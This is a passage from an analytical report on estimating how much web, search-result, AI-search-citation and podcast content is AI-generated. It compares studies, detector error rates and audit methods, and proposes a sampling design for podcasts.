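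Ahrefs, which sells search-marketing software, reported a higher number in its 2025 study of 900,000 pages, *74% of New Webpages Include AI Content*. A page could presumably "include" AI content with only one AI-written paragraph, so this is a much looser test than Graphite's. It is also more sensitive to detector errors, since one wrongly flagged passage can be enough to count a human-written page. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) lists the Ahrefs study among those that rely on opaque methods or unrepresentative samples.

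### Whole sites

He and Govindan classify sites instead of pages, looking for those whose informational text, such as news, guides or product descriptions, is mostly or entirely AI-generated. The detector Binoculars often misclassifies a single page, but if one source wrote the whole site, the detector's correct classifications will outnumber its errors once enough pages are tested.

They keep a page only if it has at least 200 tokens of English prose and most of its text doesn't appear elsewhere on the site. This removes menus, footers and template text. They score 15 such pages per site with Binoculars and record every tenth percentile of the scores, from the 10th to the 90th. A simple classifier, trained on sites of known origin, uses these nine numbers to predict whether the site is mostly AI-generated.

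The human training sites came from a 2014 crawl. For the AI sites, the researchers had eight models write new text for 1,172 of the old sites and left the layout unchanged. In at least nine out of ten trials, the classifier wrongly flagged no more than 0.12 percent of human sites and missed no more than 1.5 percent of AI sites. Given only one page per site, it missed about 15 percent of AI sites. One of the human sites it flagged hosts the Bible, which appears so often in language models' training data that every word looks predictable.

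The definition excludes sites where a model only revised human text. The researchers built 328 such sites, and the classifier flagged at most three of them in each trial.

He and Govindan then drew 1.3 million sites at random from Common Crawl's captures between January 2020 and July 2026. Only 117,069, or 9 percent, had 15 suitable pages. The classifier flagged 7.3 percent of these as AI-dominated. The researchers dated each site by the earliest capture among its sampled pages. The AI-dominated share rose from 2.0 percent for sites from the second half of 2022 to 25.0 percent for those from the first half of 2025. It then dipped, and was 20.9 percent for sites from January to July 2026.

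The dip probably reflects a failure of detection. In September 2026 He and Govindan made 67 new sites with the web-hosting company Wix's AI site builder, and their method recognised none of them, although it had recognised nearly all the sites they made with the same tool in 2025. It also missed every test site written by GPT-6.1 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5. When they replaced Binoculars with the commercial Pangram detector, the method identified all 67 Wix sites. Checking 100,000 sites would have cost more than $100,000 with Pangram, compared with about $300 with Binoculars, so they kept Binoculars and present their estimates as lower bounds.

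The sample also excludes sites with fewer than 15 pages, such as a plumber's four-page site, however much of the text a chatbot wrote. The 20.9 percent figure therefore applies to new English sites with a fair amount of prose.

Some older sites seem to have switched to AI. He and Govindan found 34,172 sites with at least four dated pages from before ChatGPT's release and four from after it. On 4,774 of these sites (14 percent), the newer pages scored as clearly more machine-like, meaning that three quarters of the newer pages fell below a level that three quarters of the older pages exceeded. The researchers shuffled the dates within each site 200 times to see how often this would happen by chance, and on average only 334 sites passed the same test. A change of human author or subject could also shift the scores, so 14 percent is not an estimate of how many sites switched.

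Most AI-dominated sites appear to exist to make money. About 80 percent had a clear financial incentive, such as advertising or a service for sale, compared with 60 percent of other sites. Many share owners. He and Govindan traced 18 to a single advertising account. Each covers one narrow topic, such as eggs, and credits its posts to an invented author with an AI-generated portrait. Together the 18 sites hold more than 290,000 posts.

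## Audits of search results and AI answers

A search engine shows only a few pages for each query, so a random sample of the web doesn't tell us how much AI content searchers see. To estimate that, researchers do a *search audit*. They choose a set of queries, collect the results from a particular place on a particular date, extract the text of each page, run a detector on it and calculate the share of pages flagged. Some give extra weight to pages near the top, which more people read. In the main audits of Google from 2025 and 2026, detectors flagged about 14 to 20 percent of the pages they checked. Google also puts its own text on almost half of its results pages, and audits of ranked pages leave that text out.

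### Choosing the queries

Search companies don't publish a full list of what people search for, so nobody outside them can draw a random sample of searches. Auditors use substitutes:

- Originality.ai chose 500 popular queries that ask for information, such as "what are carbohydrates". It left out subjects whose popularity swings, such as films and sports events.
- For an early white paper, Graphite took the top keywords for the five leading sites in each of ten categories, leaving out brand names.
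- He and Govindan used the titles of 10,000 random articles from wikiHow, a site of how-to guides.
- Allaham and Diakopoulos used questions that people had typed into AI chatbots.

These choices can change the result severalfold. In Graphite's later study of Google results, the share of articles with more than 90 percent AI text was 4.5 percent for food, 4.7 percent for news, 13.3 percent for cryptocurrency and 14.1 percent for productivity. An auditor who searched mainly for recipes would report about a third as much AI content as one who searched for productivity tips. Queries that ask for information tend to return long articles, which are easy to scan, but an audit that uses only such queries provides little evidence about searches for a shop or a particular website.

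### Place, date and device

The same query can return different pages to different people. Grossman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, ran 100 queries on Google twice at the same moment. On average, 78 percent of the pages that appeared in either run appeared in both. The overlap was 76 percent when the runs came from different cities and 69 percent when one came from a phone and the other from a desktop. Pages that drop out are usually replaced by similar ones, so an audit of thousands of results can still give a stable estimate of the share of AI-generated pages, but an audit of a few dozen queries may not.

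Auditors also lose many pages when they extract the text, because some results are videos, images or PDF files and others have too little text for a detector. In the largest audit, by Ahrefs, only 150,000 of a million ranked pages were both in the company's database and long enough to score.

### The longest series

*Amount of AI Content in Google Search Results*, by Originality.ai, tracks results back to January 2019. For every second month, the company used a search-marketing tool to find the top 20 results for its 500 queries, up to 10,000 pages. It looked for an Internet Archive copy of each page from the same period, extracted the article text and ran its own detector, counting a page as AI-generated if it scored 0.5 or more. It removed sites that don't consist of articles, such as YouTube and Reddit.

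The table shows some of the readings. The readings after January 2025 come from the study's later Hindi edition, whose written timeline ends in September 2025.

| Date | Flagged share of top-20 results |
| --- | --- |
| February 2019 | 2.27% |
| December 2023 | 8.48% |
| April 2024 | 11.34% |
| September 2024 | 11.46% |
| October 2024 | 17.96% |
| January 2025 | 19.10% |
| June 2025 | 16.51% |
| July 2025 | 19.56% |
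| September 2025 | 17.31% |

Hardly anyone was publishing AI-written articles in February 2019, so the 2.27 percent is roughly the detector's false-positive rate on these pages. If that rate has stayed the same and the detector misses nothing, the true share in September 2025 was about 15 percent. But Jabarian and Imas found that this detector missed 37 percent of passages by Claude Opus 4, and at that miss rate the true share would be about 25 percent. Half of those passages were novel excerpts, which are hard for the detector to identify, so the true share is probably between about 15 and 25 percent.

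The largest change in the series came between late September and late October 2024, when the flagged share rose by 6.5 points, more than it had risen in the previous nine months. This rise is hard to interpret because Originality.ai doesn't say whether Google's results changed or its own detector did. Since then the share has moved between 16.5 and 19.6 percent, with no clear trend.

### AI articles by position

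Graphite's *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?* covers far more queries than Originality.ai's series but only one month. Graphite collected the first two pages of Google results for 31,493 keywords in June 2025 and kept the English articles and list-style articles. It classified blocks of 500 words with a detector from the company Surfer, and counted an article as AI-generated if more than half of its text was classified that way. It counted 14 percent of all the articles, and 7 percent of those in first position, as AI-generated.

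Graphite had also measured this detector's false-positive rate at 4.2 percent and its miss rate at 0.6 percent. Correcting for these errors with the Rogan-Gladen method lowers the overall share from 14 to about 10 percent and the share in first position from 7 to about 3 percent, which widens the relative gap between them.

Graphite concluded that AI articles do badly in search by comparing their share of search results with their share of newly published articles, which it had found to be about half. But Google often ranks pages that are several years old, and people wrote nearly all the pages from before ChatGPT. If half of the ranked articles predated ChatGPT, for example, the flagged share among the newer ones would be about 28 percent. That is still well below 50 percent, but the gap is much smaller than in Graphite's comparison.

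A second test by Graphite partly avoids this problem. For each keyword whose results included both AI and human articles, the researchers picked one of each at random. The human articles ranked higher on average, by more than chance would explain. This doesn't show that Google penalises AI text, because the human articles may be on older or better-linked sites.

In June 2026, Ahrefs found that the AI share of search results varied less with rank than Graphite had found. Law (2026), in *Google Doesn’t Punish AI Content; It Punishes Bad Content (331k Pages Studied)*, reports that pages with at least 80 percent AI text made up 8.4 percent of results in first position and 11.7 percent in tenth. The simple average over the ten positions is 10.2 percent. Weighting each position by one divided by its rank, so that the first result counts ten times as much as the tenth, lowers the average only to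 9.4 percent. Weighting by rank would matter more in Graphite's data, where the share in first position was half the overall share. Part of the difference between the studies may be because Graphite included the second page of results, where it found more AI articles.

Ahrefs' figures also show how much the definition matters. The table uses the same pages in positions one to three throughout.

| A page counts as AI if AI text makes up at least | Share of pages |
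| --- | --- |
| 100% | 5.3% |
| 80% | 9.0% |
| 50% | 17.8% |
| 20% | 45.3% |

An even looser definition produced the highest figure. In 2025 Ahrefs counted pages with any AI text and got 86.5 percent, according to EMARKETER's *Google doesn’t penalize AI content*. The 50 percent definition is closest to Graphite's and gives an average of about 20 percent for the whole top ten in the 2026 data.

The median page in first position had an estimated 17 percent AI text. Law gives no error rates for the detector and no scores for pages from before ChatGPT, so it's impossible to tell whether that figure reflects widespread light use of chatbots or the score the detector typically gives a human-written page.

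The 331,000 pages in the title come from three separate samples. The first is the 150,000 ranked pages. For the second, Ahrefs took about 100,000 pages, one per domain, and checked whether Google had indexed them. It found evidence of indexing for 49 percent of pages with little AI text and 40 percent of pages with 80 percent or more. Search Engine Journal's *Google Search Results Still Rank Heavily AI-Flagged Pages* points out that these percentages are minimums, because a page can be in the index without showing the signs Ahrefs looked for. The remaining 81,000 or so pages had traffic data, and those with mostly human text appeared in search results two to three times as often as those with mostly AI text. Law suspects that AI-heavy pages tend to be worse and says their sites may also be newer.

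### An audit of Bing

He and Govindan audited Bing because, unlike Google, it gave programs the same results it showed on its website. They ran their wikiHow queries between February and August 2025 and collected the top 20 results. The results came from 59,046 sites, of which 18,169 had enough suitable pages for the researchers' method. The method classified 13.6 percent of those 18,169 sites as AI-dominated, which is again a lower bound.

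At least one AI-dominated site appeared in the top 10 for 43.8 percent of queries and in the top 20 for 63.5 percent. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 13.6 percent figure because they count queries with at least one such site. If only 5 percent of results led to AI-dominated sites and these were scattered at random, 64 percent of queries would have at least one in the top 20.

Bing ranked these sites only slightly lower than other sites, with a median position of 12 compared with 11. That contrasts with Graphite's finding for Google, though the two studies also differ in their queries, detectors and unit of counting.

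About two thirds of the AI-dominated sites in Bing's results already existed before 2023. A third of these older sites appear to be abandoned addresses that someone took over. HackySackGame.com, for instance, showed only a placeholder page in 2013 and later hosted injury advice. Most of the others seem to have changed how they produce text. On 883 of them, the detector flagged 5.4 percent of the pages from before ChatGPT and 65.3 percent of the later ones.

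### Who runs the audits

Originality.ai sells a detector, Ahrefs sells a detector and search-marketing software, and Graphite is an agency that helps companies attract search traffic. A detection company may gain if customers think AI content is everywhere, while an agency may gain if cheap AI articles seem to rank badly. The table shows what each company published about its method.

| Company | Published | Missing from the write-up |
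| --- | --- | --- |
| Originality.ai | Rules for choosing queries, a few examples, the detector threshold | Full query list, number of pages scored each time, the detector's error rates |
| Graphite | Number of keywords, the rule for classifying articles, the detector's error rates | Keyword list, number of articles scored |
| Ahrefs | Sample size at each stage, minimum page length, results for each position | How it chose the searches, the detector's error rates |

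An outsider couldn't repeat any of these three audits exactly. Academic teams publish more of their materials. Grossman and colleagues have put their queries, processed data and code online, and He and Govindan say they will release theirs after publication.

### Sources that AI search tools cite

Allaham and Diakopoulos audited the web pages cited by four generative search engines, ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They took questions on politics and health from Search Arena, a public collection of conversations with AI search tools from spring 2025. They used software to sort 11,185 English queries into 76 topics, kept the eight topics on politics or health, and removed questions that didn't concern the United States. Search Arena's only environmental questions were about the weather, so they took environmental questions from the 2023 log of a climate chatbot whose users were mostly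 in France. The final set had 712 queries, with 257 on health, 175 on politics and 280 on the environment.

The researchers wrote a program that typed each question into the engines' ordinary web pages and recorded the sources listed with the answer, because answers obtained through a programming interface can differ from what users see. About 91 percent of the 2,848 answers cited sources. The engines cited 26,266 different pages, and the researchers extracted text from 19,154 of them (73 percent).

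Pangram sorted these texts into four classes:

| Pangram's label | Pages | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highly likely AI | 2,916 | 15.2% |
| Likely AI | 140 | 0.7% |
| Possibly AI | 283 | 1.5% |
| Unlikely AI | 15,815 | 82.6% |

Allaham and Diakopoulos counted the "highly likely" and "likely" pages as AI-generated, which gives 3,056 pages, or 16 percent. They excluded the "possibly AI" pages because the label could mean that a person and a model wrote the text together or that the detector was unsure. This was stricter than their test of the detector, in which they counted most mixed articles as AI. Adding all 283 "possibly AI" pages would raise the share to only 17.4 percent.

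Two other uncertainties affect the estimate more. In the researchers' test on sites known for AI articles, the upper limit for the share of AI pages Pangram missed was 31 percent. If it missed that many, the true share would be about 23 percent. If none of the pages without extracted text were AI-generated, the flagged share of all cited pages would fall to 11.6 percent.

The share of AI-generated pages varied much more by engine than by topic. These pages made up 27.8 percent of Copilot's sources, 14.7 percent of Gemini's, 9.4 percent of Perplexity's and 7.3 percent of ChatGPT's. The next table shows the shares by engine and topic, calculated from the paper's counts. Each figure is a share of all the pages an engine cited on a topic, including those without extracted text, so the shares are somewhat too low.

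| | Health | Environment | Politics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copilot | 32% | 26% | 22% |
| Gemini | 18% | 13% | 9% |
| Perplexity | 12% | 9% | 5% |
| ChatGPT | 6% | 9% | 5% |

In the paper's results, health had the largest share of AI-generated sources (16.3 percent, compared with 13.3 percent for the environment and 11.1 percent for politics). The environment had the largest number of them, but the paper's introduction incorrectly describes it as the topic with the highest proportion.

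ChatGPT's low share of AI-generated sources is also partly due to its long source lists. It cited almost 15 pages per answer, while the others cited seven or eight. ChatGPT and Gemini each cited about 1.1 AI-generated pages per question, Copilot 2.3 and Perplexity 0.7.

Most AI-generated sources came from sites that the engines rarely cite. The 25 most cited domains, led by Wikipedia, received 23.8 percent of all citations but accounted for only 2.9 percent of the AI-generated pages. This may partly explain Copilot's result, since its 25 most cited domains supplied 16 percent of its citations, compared with 28 to 32 percent for the other engines. Some obscure sites seem to consist entirely of AI text. Pangram flagged all 62 cited pages from iere.org and all 41 from biologyinsights.com. It also flagged 61 of 520 Reddit pages and 35 of 78 from the Times of India. The researchers checked 200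 flagged pages and found none that disclosed the use of AI.

Graphite's study gives a higher figure for ChatGPT. Graphite turned 100 keywords in each of its ten categories into questions for ChatGPT and Perplexity, and found that 18 percent of the articles cited by each were AI-generated. It counted only articles, while Allaham and Diakopoulos also counted encyclopedia entries, government pages and forum threads, which are less often AI-generated.

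### How often Google writes an answer itself

The AI Overviews that Google shows at the top of some results pages are also AI-generated, and auditors can identify them without a detector. On 7 and 8 December 2025, Grossman and colleagues ran 11,500 queries with software that imitated a phone in Newark, New Jersey, and got an AI Overview for 65.6 percent of them. That average depends on their mix of queries, and the rates varied widely between groups of queries.

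| Queries | With an AI Overview |
| --- | --- |
| Complex questions from a Reddit forum | 94.6% |
| Factual questions | 86.2% |
| The same questions reduced to keywords | 76.5% |
| Representative sample of real users' queries | 51.5% |
| Shopping keywords from Amazon | 17.4% |

The 51.5 percent figure is the best of these for ordinary searches. The second and third rows show that wording alone can shift the rate by 10 percentage points. In separate tests, AI Overviews appeared for 93.8 percent of questions about American politicians but only 8.1 percent of queries about trending news.

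Companies that track search results reported slightly lower rates of AI Overviews on Google in July 2026, about 43 percent from Similarweb and 48 percent from Semrush, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Almost Half Of Google Searches Have AI Overviews & Climbing* (2026). A year earlier the same outlet had reported 13 to 20 percent. Trackers use different query lists, which may be why they disagree.

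A narrower list can give a much higher figure. *Google AI Overviews now hit 88% of tracked commercial keywords, Semrush finds* (Rijo, 2026) describes a panel of 400 American keywords of the kind people search before buying something, such as "keurig vs nespresso". The share with an AI Overview rose from 45.75 percent in September 2025 to 88 percent in August 2026. When Semrush weighted the keywords by search volume, the August share was 97 percent.

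An audit's result can depend as much on when the data were collected as on which searches were included. According to DemandSphere's *AI Overviews on branded queries tripled in September* (2026), about 27 percent of the brand-name searches that one company tracked daily had an AI Overview for most of September 2026. The share reached 90.5 percent on 27 September and then stayed above 80, so an audit that ended on 20 September would have been badly out of date a week later.

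These figures leave out AI Mode, in which Google replies with a generated answer instead of a ranked list. Goodwin (2026) reports in *Google AI Mode usage jumps 478%, driven by AI Overviews* that AI Mode accounted for 6.8 percent of searches in Similarweb's data for October 2026.

### The sources behind the answers

Auditing ranked pages also reveals little about the pages Google uses to write its answers. Grossman and colleagues found that, on average, only 18 percent of the pages in either the AI Overview's sources or the ranked results appeared in both. The first source listed in an AI Overview was on one of the 1,000 most popular domains for 40.0 percent of queries, compared with 52.7 percent for the first ranked result.

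Visokay and colleagues found more AI text on sites with few incoming links, so AI Overviews may draw on AI-generated pages more often than the ranked results do. None of these audits tested this directly.

### What a searcher reads

Counting AI Overviews greatly raises the estimated share of AI text that searchers read, but how much depends on how many people read the overviews. Tech Newsday's *Google searches without clicks reach 68% as AI features expand* (2026) reports an analysis by the research company SparkToro, which found that 68 percent of American Google searches ended without a click in the first four months of 2026.

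Suppose that 45 of every 100 searches show an AI Overview, that 32 lead to one page each, and that 16 percent of those pages are AI-generated. Each overview or page counts as one text in the table.

| Overviews that people read | Texts read per 100 searches | AI share of texts read |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 32 | 16% |
| Half | 54.5 | 51% |
| All | 77 | 65% |

The calculation is rough. SparkToro's clicks include advertisements, Google Maps and YouTube, so searchers visit fewer than 32 ordinary pages, which would raise the AI share. The calculation also excludes the short extracts under each ranked link, which people may read without clicking. The AI share also depends on the unit of measurement. If an overview has 100 words and a visitor reads 500 words of each page, AI's share of the words read would be 34 percent even if everyone read every overview.

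Overviews may also lead people to visit fewer pages. EconoTimes' *Google's AI Overviews Exceed 2.5 Billion Monthly Search Users* describes a Pew study in which people clicked on ordinary results less often when an AI summary appeared, though the study didn't show that the summaries caused the drop.

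## Counts of AI-made podcasts

Nearly all the published figures for AI's share of new podcasts come from one web page, the Podcast Index's New Feeds Report. Adam Curry and Dave Jones launched the index in 2020 as an open directory, and it now lists about 4.7 million podcasts. Small podcast apps use it to fill their catalogues. The report covers the feeds added to the index in the previous 24 hours and sorts them into likely legitimate shows, shows that AI may have made, and spam such as gambling promotions. In the second half of April 2026, the share of feeds flagged as possibly AI-made ranged from 16.7 to 45.7 percent.

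### How the report labels a show

*More new AI-generated podcasts than human ones*, an article in the daily podcast-business newsletter Podnews, reports that the tool uses AI to detect AI-generated podcasts. Neither that article nor *Podcast Index 2026 Data Analysis* (2026), a summary of one day's report, names the model, lists the fields it reads or gives an error rate. The report also shows how many new feeds have a title and a description, which companies host them and whether Apple Podcasts lists them. A program can get all of that from the feed and a directory lookup, without opening an audio file. The tool may assign the AI label the same way, but the published accounts neither confirm this nor rule it out.

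The reports also don't explain the word "authoritatively". In the report for 29 to 30 April, the tool flagged 16.7 percent of new feeds as possibly AI-generated and nearly 14 percent "authoritatively" so, which is about 190 of the 232 flagged feeds. The word may mean that the tool matched those feeds to a known AI producer, or that the makers had declared their use of AI in the feed, but both are guesses. The hosting companies RSS.com and Spreaker had made such declarations possible a month earlier.

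To build RSS.com's spam filter, staff first marked the spam shows in the company's database by hand, according to Podnews' *Fighting podcast spam with RSS.com*. They then trained a model on text features such as TF-IDF, which gives a word more weight the more often it appears in one text and the fewer other texts contain it. The filter checks every new show and every edit. It works mainly on text because spammers want their titles and descriptions to appear in searches and don't much care whether anyone plays the audio.

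Text is less reliable for identifying AI-made shows. In Cridland and Sethi's *Fixing podcasting's AI slop and spam problem*, an episode of a weekly podcast, Podnews editor James Cridland says it is "quite easy" to check whether a new show comes from AI. Later in the episode, RSS.com co-founder Alberto Betella says such shows are very difficult to spot, because their artwork looks professional, their descriptions read well and even a transcript sometimes doesn't reveal that AI made them.

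In April, Light Knot Studios was using AI to make daily shows that imitated the names and artwork of 75 history podcasts, as Podnews reported in *The company cloning famous podcasts*. The same week, Cridland found several shows with titles such as "The Rest Is History Biographies" and artwork close to that of a well-known podcast, but these had a human reader, who stumbled over the word "Carthaginian" and left the mistake in. Cridland could tell the two cases apart only by playing the audio.

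The Podcast Index could measure its tool's false-positive rate fairly easily by running it on shows whose latest episode dates from before 2022. Without that rate and some estimate of how many AI shows the tool misses, nobody can correct the flagged share for the tool's errors.

### The readings from spring 2026

Journalists have quoted the New Feeds Report on different days. The table includes figures from Cridland and Sethi's *New podcasts from AI now outnumber new podcasts from humans* (2026), another episode of the weekly podcast, and from Landymore's *Approaching Half of New Podcasts Appear to Be AI Slop*, whose figures come from Bloomberg.

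| Period in 2026 | New feeds | Possibly AI | Likely legitimate | Quoted by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One day in mid-April | not given | 45.7% | 44.6% | Podnews |
| A day or so later | not given | 30% | 54% | Cridland and Sethi |
| 29–30 April | 1,387 | 16.7% | 65% | *Podcast Index 2026 Data Analysis* |
| Another day in late April | about 2,100 | 25% | 60% | Cridland and Sethi |
| Nine days in spring | 10,871 | 39% | not given | Landymore |

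An article from early May, *More Than a Third of All New Podcasts Are AI-Generated*, gives the latest published figure in its title. Podnews' *Podcast Index* page, which collects news about that directory, has no newer figure among its items from October and early November 2026, so it's unclear whether AI's share of new podcasts has risen or fallen since the spring.

### Why the share moved so much

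Chance alone can't explain the swing. If each new show had the same probability of being AI-made, independently of the others, the AI-made share on a day with 1,387 feeds would vary by only about 2 percentage points either way.

New shows arrive in batches. Jones reported in April that a new podcast generator had added almost 500 feeds in five hours. If such a batch had landed on 29 April, the AI share would have risen from 16.7 percent (232 of 1,387 feeds) to 39 percent (732 of 1,887). The same batch would have moved the nine-day figure, about 470 AI feeds a day out of 1,200, by about 3 percentage points. The nine-day figure is therefore a better guide to the spring as a whole than any daily figure.

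Relabelling AI shows as spam explains less of the fall in the AI share. An AI-made gambling show could be labelled as either, so a tool that switched the label on such shows would change the AI share even if people uploaded the same things. In the mid-April reading, about 10 percent of feeds were neither legitimate nor AI. On 29 to 30 April, 17.5 percent were suspected spam. Even if all of that increase came from relabelled AI shows, it would account for 8 of the 29 points by which the AI share fell.

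Changes to the tool are harder to assess. The show notes for Curry and Jones's own podcast, headed *Podcast Plebicide* (Podcasting 2.0, 2026), list a "spam classifier shipping week" on 15 May and a planned "spam-cop score" in June. Both dates fall after the April readings, so neither change can have caused the swing, though an earlier, unannounced rule change by Jones could have. Readings from April and from after mid-May may come from different versions of the tool.

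Some new feeds also duplicate existing shows. On 17 April Jones described on a social network (@dave, 2026) how very old podcasts such as "Stuff You Should Know" were reappearing as new feeds with extra text in their descriptions. Another user explained that Spreaker's default settings can create a second feed when somebody imports a show. By 2 November Podnews had counted 1,706 shows on Spreaker that were also in Apple Podcasts from another host. Each copy increases the number of new feeds, which lowers the AI share if the copied show is human-made.

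If the tool's error rates stayed the same from day to day, its errors would make the real change larger than the measured one. For example, if the tool wrongly flags 5 percent of human shows and misses 20 percent of AI shows, the Rogan-Gladen correction would change 16.7 percent to 15.6 and 45.7 percent to 54. The tool's errors could have exaggerated the change only if they varied with the mix of shows.

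### How one producer moves the figure

Inception Point AI makes podcasts with synthetic hosts and earns money from advertising in them. In 2025, according to Podnews' *The podcast factory making 3,000 episodes a week*, the company had four content staff and spent about a dollar on each episode. It added 325 shows to the Podcast Index on a Tuesday in mid-April 2026, almost a fifth of all new shows that day, and 159 the next day. It once published twenty wellness shows, on subjects such as gambling addiction and panic attacks, in less than 75 minutes.

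If A is the AI share of new feeds and s is the share that one AI producer supplied, the AI share among everyone else's feeds is

(A − s) / (1 − s)

With A at 45.7 percent and s at 19 percent, the result is 33 percent. This figure is rough because it assumes that Podnews' 45.7 percent and the 325 shows refer to the same day. On the late-April day, Inception Point supplied 269 of about 2,100 new feeds, or about 12 percent, and leaving them out lowers the AI share from 25 to about 15 percent. The company accounted for nearly half of the AI feeds on both days. Without its feeds, the AI share still fell by more than half between the two days, so other producers must have uploaded less or the tool must have labelled their shows differently.

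The company's catalogue has also been very unstable:

- Its Quiet Please brand had 4,749 shows on Spreaker when Indicator's *This podcast company went all in on AI. It shows* came out.
- In April 2026 Podnews found more than 8,000 of its shows in the Podcast Index, which seemed to have removed others.
- Quartz later put the number at more than 10,000 active shows.
- By the end of September it had 300 active shows, according to Podnews' *Was Inception Point AI just a PR stunt?* (2026), and was no longer trying to make money from them.

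Wright told an interviewer that some of the company's publicity was "a PR strategy to get attention", but told Podnews that the catalogue was never a stunt. The company now calls itself Liquid Studios and says it transforms existing content. If both of the last two counts are right, about 97 percent of its shows stopped publishing within months. Adding up the daily launches would have given a far too high estimate of how many AI shows were still running by the autumn.

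Human podcasters abandon shows too. Lewis notes in *Podcast Index Statistics* that the index regularly removes duplicates and "podflashes", shows that stopped after one episode. A fair estimate of AI's share of active shows would need survival rates for both AI-made and human-made shows.

The departure of one large producer doesn't mean that AI-made podcasts have stopped appearing. In November 2026 Podnews expected a new source of such shows in *More fake shows on the way, as Meta’s Muse gets into podcasting* (2026), and its *An AI slopcaster returns* (2026) described a producer who had returned to target sports podcasts.

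### Shows, episodes and downloads

Daily News Network, another AI producer, runs just over 400 locally branded feeds, which together published roughly 11,000 episodes a day in early 2026. The table compares the network with Inception Point at the time of Indicator's article, when Inception Point said it was publishing 3,000 episodes a week.

| | Inception Point AI | Daily News Network |
| --- | --- | --- |
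| Shows | 4,749 | about 400 |
| Episodes a day | about 430 | about 11,000 |
| Episodes per show per day | 0.09 | 27 |

Daily News Network had less than a tenth as many shows but published about 25 times as many episodes. It would appear in the New Feeds Report only on days when it launched a feed, so its 11,000 episodes would add nothing to the AI share on most days.

Indicator's *This AI-generated podcast network publishes 11,000 episodes a day* describes an episode of the network's Durham News Today that repeats almost all the facts in a story from Duke University's student newspaper, often in the same order. Indicator found almost 30 more episodes that seemed to borrow heavily from the paper. They typically came out about 15 minutes after the articles went online, which suggests very little human involvement.

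AI-made shows are a much smaller share of the whole directory than of new shows. If the index added 470 AI feeds every day for a year and removed none, they would total about 172,000, or under 4 percent of its present 4.7 million shows. Many of those 4.7 million no longer publish anything, so AI's share of active shows would be higher.

Download figures are the nearest thing to evidence about audiences, and they're poor evidence. Inception Point claimed 10 million downloads since September 2023, which is about 2,100 for each of its 4,749 shows. The claim comes without a total for all podcasts over the same period, so it doesn't give a share. Several things also separate a download from a willing listener:

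- Apple Podcasts may automatically fetch three or four episodes of a show, according to Cridland, so one curious listener can produce several downloads.
- Some requests come from software. Sounds Profitable's *Industry on Generative AI Podcast Content* reports that web browsers accounted for a significant part of April's downloads at the hosting companies Buzzsprout and Transistor, and that the industry largely blames AI scrapers that look like browsers in the logs.
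- Some listeners wanted a different show. The maker of *History of the Germans* complained that people who stumbled on Light Knot's copy would think it was the real podcast.
- The advertisements come first. A listener to an Inception Point show typically hears two before the synthetic host starts, so the company can earn money from people who leave at once.

Changing the minimum length of a download would hardly help. When RSS.com tested lowering it from 60 to 30 seconds, its totals changed by about 1 percent, according to the notes for Curry and Jones's podcast. A new video format makes the problem worse, because playing ten seconds fetches more than a minute of material, and the server can't measure how much the viewer watched.

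OP3, an open service that measures downloads for podcasts that choose to use it, may not be a better source, because its operator, John Spurlock, had been removing Inception Point's shows from an OP3 report, according to Sethi. Curry and Jones (2025) had already discussed text-to-speech podcasts on OP3 in *Nuts & Logs*. A ranking that excludes such shows is useful to advertisers but can't be used to measure the shows' share of listening.

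In Sounds Profitable's *30% of Podcast Consumers Have Used AI to Discover Podcasts* (2026), most podcast listeners rejected the idea of AI-generated hosts. This finding describes their attitudes, and they may still listen to synthetic hosts without recognising them, as often happened in Müller and Choong's game. A survey that asked people whether they had heard an AI podcast would therefore count only the ones they recognised.

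### Listening to the shows

Over several days, Indicator's reporter listened to 19 full episodes from Inception Point's catalogue, 202 minutes in all, and sampled or reviewed dozens more. The episodes contained startling groans, nonsensical sentences and randomly repeated words. When the audio worked properly, the reporter found that the scripts used a lot of metaphor and offered little beyond basic facts.

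Podnews found similar faults. In a Spanish biography of the writer Julio Cortázar, a voice switched to English eight minutes in and asked which of two people the script should cover. Another episode ended with the words "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that". Nothing in the Spanish audio disclosed that AI had made it. But Cridland checked every claim in one of the company's episodes on vaccination and found no errors.

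These checks are good evidence about the shows' quality but not about how common AI-made podcasts are, because the reporters already knew who had made the shows. They also can't establish how common the faults are. Even if Indicator had picked its 19 episodes at random and found a fault in five of them, the true rate in the catalogue could still be anywhere from roughly 10 to 50 percent.

### What a random sample would look like

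The Podcast Index publishes data that would allow a much better estimate. Cridland's *Data mining the Podcast Index and RSS feeds* describes a file of every public feed in the index, updated weekly. The file is about 1.8 gigabytes to download and 5 gigabytes unzipped, and anyone can search it with free database software. It lists each show's title, author, host, web address, number of episodes and date of the latest episode.

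The ordinary file leaves out shows that the index has confirmed as AI-generated or spam, so a sample from it would miss many of the shows the researcher wants to count. Cridland raised this problem in April, and Jones planned a second, complete version for researchers, which a study would need.

A researcher would first define the population. For active shows, that could be every feed with an episode in the past year, minus duplicates, which one of Cridland's queries finds by matching title and number of episodes. For new shows, the researcher could compare successive weekly files and keep the feeds that appear for the first time. Three months of files would be much safer than one, because a single batch of new feeds can dominate a day or even a week.

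The researcher would then draw shows at random and pick one recent episode from each. They would run an audio detector on clips from throughout the episode and apply the majority rule (more than half of the clips flagged). They would need to count chatbot scripts read by people separately, using transcripts.

Shows in the same file whose latest episode came out before 2022 can serve as the negative control. Known AI episodes are harder to find, but the researcher could collect some from producers who admit to using synthetic hosts and make others with current tools such as NotebookLM.

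The table gives the expected 95 percent margins if the whole procedure catches 90 percent of AI episodes and wrongly flags 2 percent of human ones, and if the researcher measured those rates on 500 AI and 1,000 human episodes. The margins are calculated with the variance formula of Rosin and colleagues.

| Shows sampled | If the true share is 30% | If the true share is 3% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | ± 4.6 points | ± 2.3 points |
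| 2,000 | ± 2.5 points | ± 1.4 points |
| 10,000 | ± 1.5 points | ± 1.1 points |

With a sample of 2,000 new shows, the estimate for a true share of 30 percent would therefore fall between about 27.5 and 32.5 percent, a much narrower range than the spread of the April readings. For active shows, where the share is probably much lower, the false-positive rate matters most. Testing the detector on 5,000 old episodes instead of 1,000 would narrow the margin for a 3 percent share from 1.4 to 1.1 points, about as much as sampling 8,000 more shows. The margins also assume the detector works as well on recent podcasts as on the test episodes, which is doubtful for voices from new generators.

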